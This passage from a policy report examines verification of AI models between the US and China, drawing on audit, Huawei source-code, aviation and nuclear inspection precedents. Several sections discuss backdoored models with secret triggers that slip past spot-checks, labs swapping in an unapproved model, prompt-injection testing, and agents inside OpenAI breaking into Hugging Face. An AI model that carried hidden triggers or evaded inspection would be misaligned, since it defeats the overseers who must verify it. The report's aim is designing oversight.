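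The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at science and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well. Even within hacking, AISI's separate tests of V4 gave mixed results. On short tasks, V4 was comparable to a leading model released five months earlier, but in a long simulated break-in it did worse than a weaker American model that was seven months older. Each attempt at the break-in cost an estimated $1.19 with V4, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with V4.

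Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3 also looked better than the government test results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 published benchmarks, of which K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In the joint hacking test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes say the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. They published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so this was not yet a normal open-weight test.

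### Are the tests fair?

A Chinese lab has some reason to doubt that CAISI is a neutral tester. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an earlier CAISI report on DeepSeek to warn against relying on foreign AI.

CAISI's best defence is that it chose its set of tests for V4 before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Some of its findings are favourable to Chinese developers. In its tests of GLM-5.2, none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack the model by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. But DeepSeek cannot check whether PortBench is sound, because the test's questions are secret.

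Small differences in setup can also change scores. Z.ai recommends a special instruction for maths problems, and CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, while the joint report on K3 two weeks later gives GLM-5.2 24 percent. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore mean very little.

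The comparison of safeguards is the least even. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' external filters on, and the Chinese models as weights without added filters. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai's online service might have blocked more of these questions, but CAISI did not test it. The method makes sense for judging the danger of an open release, since a criminal can run the model without filters and strip out its refusals, but it is a poor way to judge how carefully Z.ai protects its own service.

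### What Chinese evaluators test

Chinese organisations test models from both countries too. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, 40 percent of the models scored above 80 on safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. Both are made by American companies, which makes it hard to accuse Concordia AI of national bias.

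Only four models scored above 80 on honesty, and 30 percent scored below 50. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold by August.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, and crossing a red line means the developer should suspend the model's development or release. The lab's first round of tests, in 2025, covered seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves, and placed every recent frontier model in the green or yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the assessment in February. The lab and American testers could usefully compare where they set these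 lines, because they could do so without revealing any test questions.

Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's testing. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese companies could register their models for tests in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expected to do badly could presumably stay away, so a list of certified models may make the industry look safer than it is.

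The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's official counterpart to the Western institutes. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to Chinese policy experts with international ties. After the Bletchley summit, they wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad while fitting China's domestic politics. Because the association is a network of existing institutions, an American official who wanted to compare test methods might have to deal with the member that ran the test.

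### What a Chinese tester cannot see

A Chinese institute can test Claude or OpenAI's leading GPT models only through each company's interface, if it can get an account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

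Even a working account leaves large gaps. If Claude fails to answer a question about pathogens, the tester may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The company can also update the model halfway through a test. The questions pass through the company's servers, so a Chinese institute cannot keep them secret from the lab it is testing. By contrast, when CAISI tests GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai never sees the questions.

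American labs give some outsiders more access than customers get. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that worked with CAISI, UK AISI, METR and several other Western groups before release. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. A similar arrangement for a Chinese institute would require the lab's consent and probably an export licence. The evaluators now embedded in American labs all come from Western organisations.

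This imbalance weakens China's position in any negotiation over testing, because Washington has little reason to offer access to closed American models while it can test most Chinese ones without giving anything in return. That could change if Beijing restricts open releases. In July, Chinese officials discussed export limits that might cover open-weight models, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. When new AI export controls followed in October, Concordia AI argued that they would not end open-weight releases. But if China's strongest models did become closed, CAISI would need Chinese consent to test them properly. Each government could then offer the other a few weeks with an unfiltered model on a supervised server.

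## Foreign inspectors in Chinese companies: audit files and Huawei's source code

Testing an unfiltered model on a supervised server would mean showing a company's secrets to foreign officials on terms both governments accept. Two useful precedents involve Chinese companies. American inspectors have read auditors' files on Chinese firms, and a laboratory that British intelligence officials helped oversee spent about a decade examining Huawei's source code.

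### Why China kept audit files closed

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the American regulator that checks the work of accounting firms. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Firms that audit companies whose shares trade in the United States must accept its inspections, even if the firms are based abroad. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and why it was satisfied, rather than auditing the company again. The papers can include bank confirmations, samples of contracts and notes of conversations with managers.

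By 2022 the PCAOB was inspecting audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but its *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes more than a decade of obstruction in mainland China and Hong Kong. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces part of the dispute to China Securities Regulatory Commission rules from 2009 that restricted foreign access to audit documents on national security grounds. Under these rules, working papers had to stay in China, and Chinese regulators were expected to lead any inspection there. A later change to China's securities law also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence in the country on their own.

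Some of the concern was reasonable, because an auditor's file on a state-owned oil company might describe contracts with ministries, and one on an internet company might contain customers' personal details. But the restrictions also covered companies with nothing of military interest, and they made fraud harder for American investors to detect.

The accounting firms faced conflicting US and Chinese laws. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest global firms for withholding papers, and they replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. The two governments signed a memorandum in 2013 but, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022), negotiated over access for years afterwards. The largest four firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but regular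 inspections still did not begin. Fining the auditors had little effect because Beijing decided whether they could comply. A Chinese AI lab would be in a similar position if Washington demanded its training records.

### The delisting law

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required the PCAOB to determine each year whether a foreign government was preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. If a company's auditor was covered by such a finding three years in a row, the SEC would ban trading in the company's shares.

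The PCAOB made its first findings against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, so a third set in 2023 could have led to a ban. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* estimated that about 200 companies, worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, were at risk.

The law was harsh on honest companies, which could lose their listing over a decision their government had made. But it put pressure on Beijing, which could lift the restrictions. It also set a deadline and stated clearly how China could avoid the penalty. American negotiators could not simply trade the requirement away for a concession on tariffs, because Congress had written it into law.

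Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an incentive to credit Congress, but the timing supports her claim. More than a decade of talks had produced little, and China agreed to full inspections within two years of the law.

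Five large state-owned companies, including the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, chose to leave instead. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, they announced that they would delist from New York. They cited the cost of keeping the listings and the low trading volume there, although many observers suspected that secrecy also mattered. A threat to exclude companies from a market works only on those that want to stay, and companies with the most sensitive files may have the strongest reason to leave.

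### What the 2022 protocol allowed

On 26 August 2022, the United States and China signed a Statement of Protocol on inspecting audit firms based in China. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* says it came with two further agreements, one on inspections and one on investigations.

Under the protocol, the PCAOB alone chooses which accounting firms and audits to examine and which possible violations to investigate. Its staff can see complete working papers, keep the information they need, and interview or take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

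Chinese officials could not black out sensitive passages, but the SEC describes a "view only" procedure for a limited class of restricted data, including personal information. Inspectors can read this data but cannot take a copy away. This protects the data better than an ordinary document request does, but inspectors may later need a copy to prove a violation.

The Chinese securities regulator described the arrangement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese authorities, who would also take part in interviews. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) likewise reports that the regulator facilitated every interview the PCAOB requested. Both accounts can be true if the Americans decide what to inspect and Chinese officials arrange the access. Each government could therefore tell its own public that it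 had protected its authority. The risk was that auditors would speak less freely with a Chinese official involved.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, warned that the deal would matter only if inspections worked, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The PCAOB had until the end of the year to decide whether they did.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

In September 2022 the PCAOB sent 32 staff to Hong Kong. According to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*, they spent nine weeks examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong. The PCAOB says its inspections team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal. The staff read thousands of pages, interviewed auditors and took testimony. Orrick reports that the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing, and that the PCAOB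 was able to transfer documents to the United States.

Eight audits is a small sample when about 200 companies are at risk, but the inspectors could choose which audits to examine, which made the sample much more informative than a random one. The PCAOB reports that they chose some of the types of audit China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. If Beijing had been willing to open the files on 180 of the companies but not on the other 20, a random sample of eight would have had a more than 40 percent chance of missing all 20.

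Chinese shares rose sharply on news that the on-site work had ended. The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* attributes the rise to hopes that the Americans were satisfied and that China would relax its COVID restrictions. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access, and it withdrew its 2021 findings, which restarted the three-year clock.

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it examined and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In these seven audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its conclusions, though the company's accounts might still have been accurate. The results are important because the two firms held 40 percent of the market for auditing US-listed companies from the mainland and Hong Kong (Rappler, 2023). But the inspectors had picked the eight audits deliberately,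 so their deficiency rate of 88 percent cannot be applied to the whole market. Across all the firms it inspected that year, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 40 percent of audits.

China thus gave inspectors the access they required, but they found its auditors' work deficient. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* stresses that the PCAOB's decision about delisting concerned only access. This was probably essential to the bargain, because Beijing would have had a strong reason to hide the worst files if bad findings had triggered delisting.

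An AI agreement could copy that separation. A lab that opened its records would keep its reward even if inspectors found a badly run safety test, which the two sides would deal with separately. This protection would need a limit, because no government would go on rewarding a lab that had shown inspectors a dangerous model and refused to fix it.

### From 2023 to Shanghai

Congress strengthened its threat soon after the inspections by cutting the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB can also make a new finding without waiting for its annual review.

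The board used its access to punish firms as well as inspect them. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. It imposed the largest fines because staff at PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms had shared answers to internal training tests. China continued to admit inspectors after these cases, which suggests that it had accepted more than a single visit for show. Earlier in 2023, Beijing had also dropped the requirement in its 2009 rules that Chinese regulators take the main role in inspections on its territory.

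The PCAOB then became less active. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before Williams left in July, and five in the rest of the year. The figures cover firms everywhere, so they do not show that the board was lenient with China, but they do show that an inspector's own government can weaken an inspection system without obstruction from the other side.

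In February 2026 the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). One way to do so might be to clean up the papers before the inspectors arrive, which the protocol's rule against redaction would not catch.

The agreement was still working that October, when the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China. He watched his staff inspect audits in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes this as the first visit to China by a head of the board. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards, and that continued complete access was central to the cooperation.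 The agreement has now lasted four years, through a change of American president and several rounds of tariffs.

### What could take the place of delisting

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had no comparable threat to make when it visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026, and it could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. The commission had called the year before for tighter export controls and more sanctions (Wang 2026, *The Uninvited Inspectors*), so the companies had little to gain from meeting it.

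An American negotiator who wanted access to Chinese AI labs would have several possible sources of pressure, none of them as convenient as delisting.

| What Washington could withhold or offer | Whom it would affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A US stock listing | Alibaba, but not labs without shares traded in the United States | A lab can raise money in Hong Kong or from private investors |
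| Advanced chips | Nearly every large Chinese lab | Washington already restricts them, so it would have to offer more, which would help a rival catch up |
| Rented computing in data centres outside China | Labs short of chips at home | The same problem, though the supplier can end a rental |
| Removal from the Entity List | Z.ai and other listed firms | It gives unlisted labs no reason to cooperate |
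| Access to American cloud platforms and business customers | Labs that want to sell abroad | People can still download open weights |

Rented computing seems the closest match. A government could limit the amount, approve it for a year at a time, and renew it only if inspectors had received full access, much as the PCAOB reviews China each year. Selling chips would give Washington less control, because it could not easily take them back. Still, either offer would trade computing power for safety access, which Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should refuse to do.

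Export restrictions are also already part of a wider trade negotiation. Mondaq's *Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* notes that neither government mentioned American export controls in its account of the May 2026 summit, and that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. A lab has less reason to open its records to avoid a penalty if the president can delay that penalty to protect a trade deal. Congress could make the penalty automatic, as it did for audits, though American chip companies would lobby hard over the terms.

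### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

British telephone companies began buying large amounts of Huawei equipment in the 2000s. The equipment was competitive, but officials worried about the company's ties to the Chinese state. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain to address these fears. Its staff examined Huawei's products for weaknesses and reported to the British authorities and the network operators.

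According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for it and employed its few dozen staff. But the staff held British security clearances, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had a say in senior appointments.

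From 2015 an Oversight Board reported each year on whether the arrangement was protecting British networks. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and its members came from the government, the telephone companies and Huawei. Ernst & Young audited the laboratory's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Its audit for the 2020 report found no major concerns, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

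The Oversight Board published some of the harshest official criticism Huawei had received anywhere, even though Huawei owned the whole laboratory. On paper, that looks like a worse conflict of interest than Anthropic paying Accenture to evaluate it. Huawei's money mattered less because British officials chaired the board. An AI lab could likewise pay for its inspectors if someone else chose them and controlled what they published.

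### Binary equivalence

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the equipment runs. The staff in Banbury read Huawei's source code, but Huawei could have shown them clean code while supplying British networks with equipment that ran binaries built from something else.

To rule this out, an inspector can compile the source code and compare the result with the program in the network. Call the source code S, the compiler with all its settings C, and the program in the network B. The inspector checks whether

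C(S) = B

If every bit matches, the two files are binary equivalent. In practice, the inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash.

A match is strong evidence that the source code the inspector read produced the program in the network, provided that nobody has rigged the compiler. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because many compilers insert the date, time or a folder name into the binary, and two versions of a compiler can translate the same line differently. An honest company can therefore fail the test unless it controls its build process closely enough to produce the same file twice.

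Huawei did not have that control. In its 2018 report, the Oversight Board said for the first time that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. One reason was that the centre could not be confident that the source code it had examined was the code used to build the software in British networks. The board also worried about old third-party components that their suppliers would soon stop supporting.

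The 2019 report was more critical, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering (quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019) and no material progress on the previous year's problems. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, widely used security software, in four versions, so an engineer fixing a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. Fortune reports that an attacker could use the defects to stop networks from working.

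British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) replied that the report showed its equipment had no backdoors, or secret ways in. The report did not support this stronger claim, because the inspectors could not match the source code to the programs in use and so could not rule out a backdoor in those programs. Huawei's poor engineering was probably not malicious, but it prevented the company from proving that its equipment had no backdoors.

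### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. On 14 July it reversed the decision. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The immediate reason was a new American sanction in May, which restricted the supply to Huawei of chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to use replacement parts whose security the NCSC could not vouch for. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes its late publication partly to the work needed to analyse the sanctions. Pressure from the Trump administration and members of the governing party also made it harder to keep Huawei, and it is difficult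 to separate that pressure from the technical argument.

HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reports that Huawei made progress on binary equivalence during 2020, but finds no overall improvement in the quality of its software. By then the UK government had already decided to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, so a better build process could not win back the UK 5G market.

This history gives a Chinese AI lab a reason to be wary. Huawei opened its source code, paid for the inspection, endured years of public criticism and still lost its place in Britain's 5G networks. Britain had never promised to keep buying from Huawei in return for access, and it would have been unwise to do so. The PCAOB did promise that access would end the threat of delisting, and it kept that promise. A lab's lawyers would want to know whether they were being promised a specific benefit in return for access.

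### Is the tested model the one in use?

An inspector who tests an AI model has to know that the lab is using the same copy. Suppose a lab gives an inspector a file of weights, and the inspector tests it and records its hash. If the file the lab later uses to serve customers has the same hash, the inspector tested the right weights.

This is easier than Huawei's case in one respect, because the test runs the weights directly and the inspector doesn't have to compile source code or reproduce the lab's training run. But the inspector needs the hash of the file that is actually running, and a dishonest lab could report the hash of the approved file while running another. Confirming this reliably would require access to the machines or one of the technical proofs that researchers are developing.

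A mismatch could also have an innocent cause, as it did with compilers. Labs often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file completely but most answers very little. The lab could avoid this by giving the inspector the rounded version or letting the inspector repeat the rounding.

Two services with identical weights can still behave differently, because a service also includes filters, tools such as web search, and instructions like the one that raised GLM-5.2's maths scores. An inspector would therefore need to record the whole setup and repeat the check after each update.

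Without access to the machines, an inspector could put the same questions to the approved copy and the public service. Suppose the lab has swapped in a different model that gives a noticeably different answer to 2 percent of questions. If both models answer consistently, the chance that 200 random questions reveal no difference is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2 percent. But if the substitute behaves differently on only one question in 100,000, perhaps because someone has given it a secret trigger phrase, 200 questions will miss the difference 99.8 percent of the time. Asking questions can catch a careless substitution but probably not a carefully hidden one.

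Matching the tested copy to the copy in use is also less useful to an AI inspector than it was to the staff in Banbury. A skilled engineer can find a backdoor by reading source code, but nobody can yet reliably find one by reading a model's weights. If the tested copy contains a secret trigger, the copy in use will contain it too, and the hashes will still match.

The check also doesn't cover other models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a perfect match on its public service would not have revealed the danger. An inspector monitoring internal use needs a list of the models a lab is running and a way to tell whether the list is complete.

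### How far the precedents apply

The inspected companies wanted something from the inspecting country. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and Huawei wanted British customers. This seriously weakens any argument that a Chinese lab would admit American inspectors out of goodwill.

The problem is even bigger in the other direction, because Beijing could not threaten to shut Anthropic out of the Chinese market when Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Neither precedent shows that an American lab would open its files to Chinese officials. The two governments might agree to mutual inspections, each admitting inspectors so that it can send its own, but that would be a different bargain from the ones the PCAOB and Britain made.

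Another objection is that audit papers are less sensitive than weights. A competitor who steals an auditor's file learns about a company but still has to build a rival business, while someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model straight away. The objection is strong if an inspector wants to take away a copy, as the PCAOB may do with most audit papers.

A view-only rule could protect a model's weights well if the weights stay at the lab and the lab controls every cable, phone and storage device in the room. An inspector can't memorise hundreds of billions of weights the way they could memorise a customer's name in an audit file. The inspector might still learn how the lab designed the model, and could save enough of the model's answers to help train another model to imitate it (distillation). Huawei's source code is a closer comparison than audit papers because it was valuable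 intellectual property, and Huawei let people with British security clearances study it for years.

Most Chinese labs already publish their weights, so their secrets are more likely to be in records of training data, failed experiments and the source of their chips. The PCAOB's method may suit those records better than Huawei's. A domestic auditor could examine the lab and record its checks in working papers, and foreign inspectors could then choose which papers to read. The inspectors would see far less of the lab than an embedded evaluator does. But the auditors could be as careless as those the PCAOB inspected, so the inspectors would sometimes need to ask for the original records too.

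## Safety data in civil aviation and nuclear power

American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit files because Congress had threatened to ban the companies' shares from US exchanges. Airlines and nuclear operators tell each other about embarrassing failures under much less pressure. Both industries have had disasters that an earlier warning from another company might have prevented, and the public tends to blame either industry as a whole for one company's accident.

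### Who investigates a plane crash

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating a crash that involves more than one country. The country where the aircraft comes down leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who takes part and may bring advisers. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* defines the state of manufacture as the one with jurisdiction over the company responsible for final assembly, which for a Boeing is the United States. A country involved only because its citizens died in the crash has fewer rights. Its expert can visit the scene, see facts already approved for release and receive the final report, according to ICAO, the UN agency that administers the convention.

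When the manufacturer's country takes part in a foreign accident investigation, the lead investigators get help from people who know the aircraft, and the manufacturer's country finds out early whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, says one of its aims in foreign investigations is to find safety problems that affect American aviation.

The annex also includes rules meant to keep witnesses willing to talk. ICAO's 2010 edition requires investigators to work separately from any proceedings that assign blame. They may not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation unless a judicial authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. They also may not publish the names of the people involved.

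According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the country leading a crash investigation should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months. If it misses the 12-month deadline, it should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. The other participants need its consent to release anything.

### Reports without names

Annex 13 applies after an accident or a serious near miss. For smaller mistakes, the United States relies on pilots to report themselves. In 1974 a United crew approaching Washington misread the approach instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misread the same instructions and hit the same mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

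The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts can call them with questions. They then send the strip back and remove details that could identify the person or airline before adding the report to a public database.

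The FAA also generally does not fine people who report their own violations, or suspend their licences, if the violation was accidental, they reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. China has run its own confidential reporting system, based at a civil aviation university, since 2004.

These databases are good for finding hazards, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a hazard is. Reports about a confusing runway may double because the runway has become more dangerous, or only because pilots have heard that others were reporting it.

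Removing names from reports would work less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of several hundred advanced agents, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often identify the lab. An AI scheme could still protect the engineer who reported a problem, and it could combine several labs' cases before publishing a warning.

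### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation and reported a month later that it had found nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew or the weather. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported at the time that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was helping to download data from both damaged flight recorders.

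The NTSB did that work in its Washington laboratory. *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) reports that the NTSB found the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising, and the engines slowed down. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the cockpit voice recorder kept recording on its battery. The NTSB recovered four voice recordings, sent them to the CAAC and kept no copy.

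Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. A former NTSB investigator quoted in CNA's *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle* thinks the back-and-forth movement of the control wheel looks like two people fighting over it. The data make a deliberate act the most likely explanation. They do not show who did it or why, but the voice recordings might.

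#### How the data became public

The first disclosure was a leak in May 2022, when the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the American assessment as saying that someone in the cockpit had caused the dive. A critic named Qiao, quoted by the news site Aviacionline, objected that only the CAAC had the right to publish findings. The rule did require China's consent for anyone else to publish them, and China had not given it.

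The second disclosure was lawful, at least in the United States. The federal statute reproduced in ICAO's *United States SIP practices* requires the NTSB to keep its records of a foreign investigation secret until the lead country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, and then to release them. The United States has formally notified ICAO that it departs from Annex 13 on this point.

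In March 2024, just before the two years were up, the NTSB's Sathya Silva warned the head of the CAAC's accident investigation division that requests for the data might soon arrive. She said the NTSB would rather the CAAC published any data in its final report, according to *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial online copy of their emails. The CAAC did not publish a final report. A Chinese citizen requested the records in January 2026, and the NTSB posted them on its website on 1 May.

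| Evidence | Who holds it | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data | The NTSB and the CAAC | The NTSB's report on the data, released in 2026 |
| Four cockpit voice recordings | The CAAC only | Nothing |
| Emails between the investigators | The NTSB and the CAAC | Copies with passages blacked out |
| Final report | The CAAC, if it has written one | Nothing |

#### China's silence

The CAAC has published no update since 2024. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* relays a Hong Kong outlet's claim that the agency refused a request for information, citing "potential risks to national security and social stability". The claim rests on an unverified document that circulated on Chinese social media. Officials could plausibly fear the public reaction to evidence that a pilot at a state-owned airline had killed his passengers, but the CAAC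 has previously denied that the crash was intentional.

As of 13 November 2026 there was still no final report. Only about half of investigations under Annex 13 end in a published one, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The head of the Flight Safety Foundation told Claims Journal that investigators usually say they have too few expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose.

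Not publishing the crash report may now cost China business. Reuters' *US should not certify Chinese aircraft, restrict investments in China’s aerospace sector* describes a November report in which the House Select Committee on China says the FAA should not let Chinese-made aircraft fly in the United States, partly because the crash report is missing. Beijing could conclude that it should publish the report, or that Washington will use any accident against it in trade disputes.

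The technical cooperation held up much better than the publication rules. During the investigation, China cancelled military talks with the United States and refused a crisis call. Yet in March 2024, almost two years after the newspaper leak, the CAAC's chief accident investigator thanked the NTSB for its "great support" and asked for a video meeting. The two agencies had a narrow job, and their staff knew each other. The United States had also got the evidence it most needed from the case, about whether other 737s were in danger.

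An AI agreement could give the country where a model was built a place in the investigation of an incident, as aviation does for the country where an aircraft was manufactured. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China would lead the investigation and the United States would take part. In the aviation case, China had the aircraft's recorders and chose to send them to Washington, but the agents' records would be on the lab's servers in the United States, so the Chinese investigators would have to ask for almost everything.

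The crash also suggests two rules for handling such records. Each government should say at the start when its own law will force it to publish. An outside laboratory should also be able to analyse the most sensitive files without keeping them; the NTSB, for example, had no audio to release.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Like the TWA crash, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident followed a near miss that could have served as a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water too soon, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. In March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open there, the operators made much the same mistake, and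 about half the core melted.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants. The Soviet Union and its allies did not take part. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, plant operators saw that an unsafe reactor anywhere threatened all of them. Italy, for instance, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants within three years.

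Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity company, led the effort to bring the Soviet bloc into the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. WANO opened centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. Its members were plant operators, not governments or regulators, so an engineer from Ukraine could discuss a faulty pump with one from the US state of Georgia without either representing a government.

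Chinese operators joined the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) as the country built its nuclear industry. China's two largest nuclear companies, China National Nuclear Corporation and China General Nuclear (CGN), are members, and WANO has an office in Shanghai. American operators take part through WANO's Atlanta centre, which works closely with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2019 the US Commerce Department put CGN on the Entity List, as it later did with the AI lab Z.ai, but CGN and the American operators remained members of WANO.

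### What happens in a peer review

A WANO peer review usually brings a team of 15 or more engineers and managers from other plants, often from several countries, to a site for two or three weeks. They watch a shift change in the control room, follow a maintenance crew, and check what people do against written standards. If a technician skips a step, the reviewers try to find out why, and whether others skip it too. They confirm the facts with the plant's staff as they go.

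At the end of a review, the reviewers tell the plant's managers and the company's chief executive where the plant falls short and what it does well. A follow-up team later checks what has changed. Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has expected each plant to have a review at least every four years, and each new reactor to have one before it starts up. The reviewers cannot close a plant or force their way in, though some arms inspectors can at least try to force entry.

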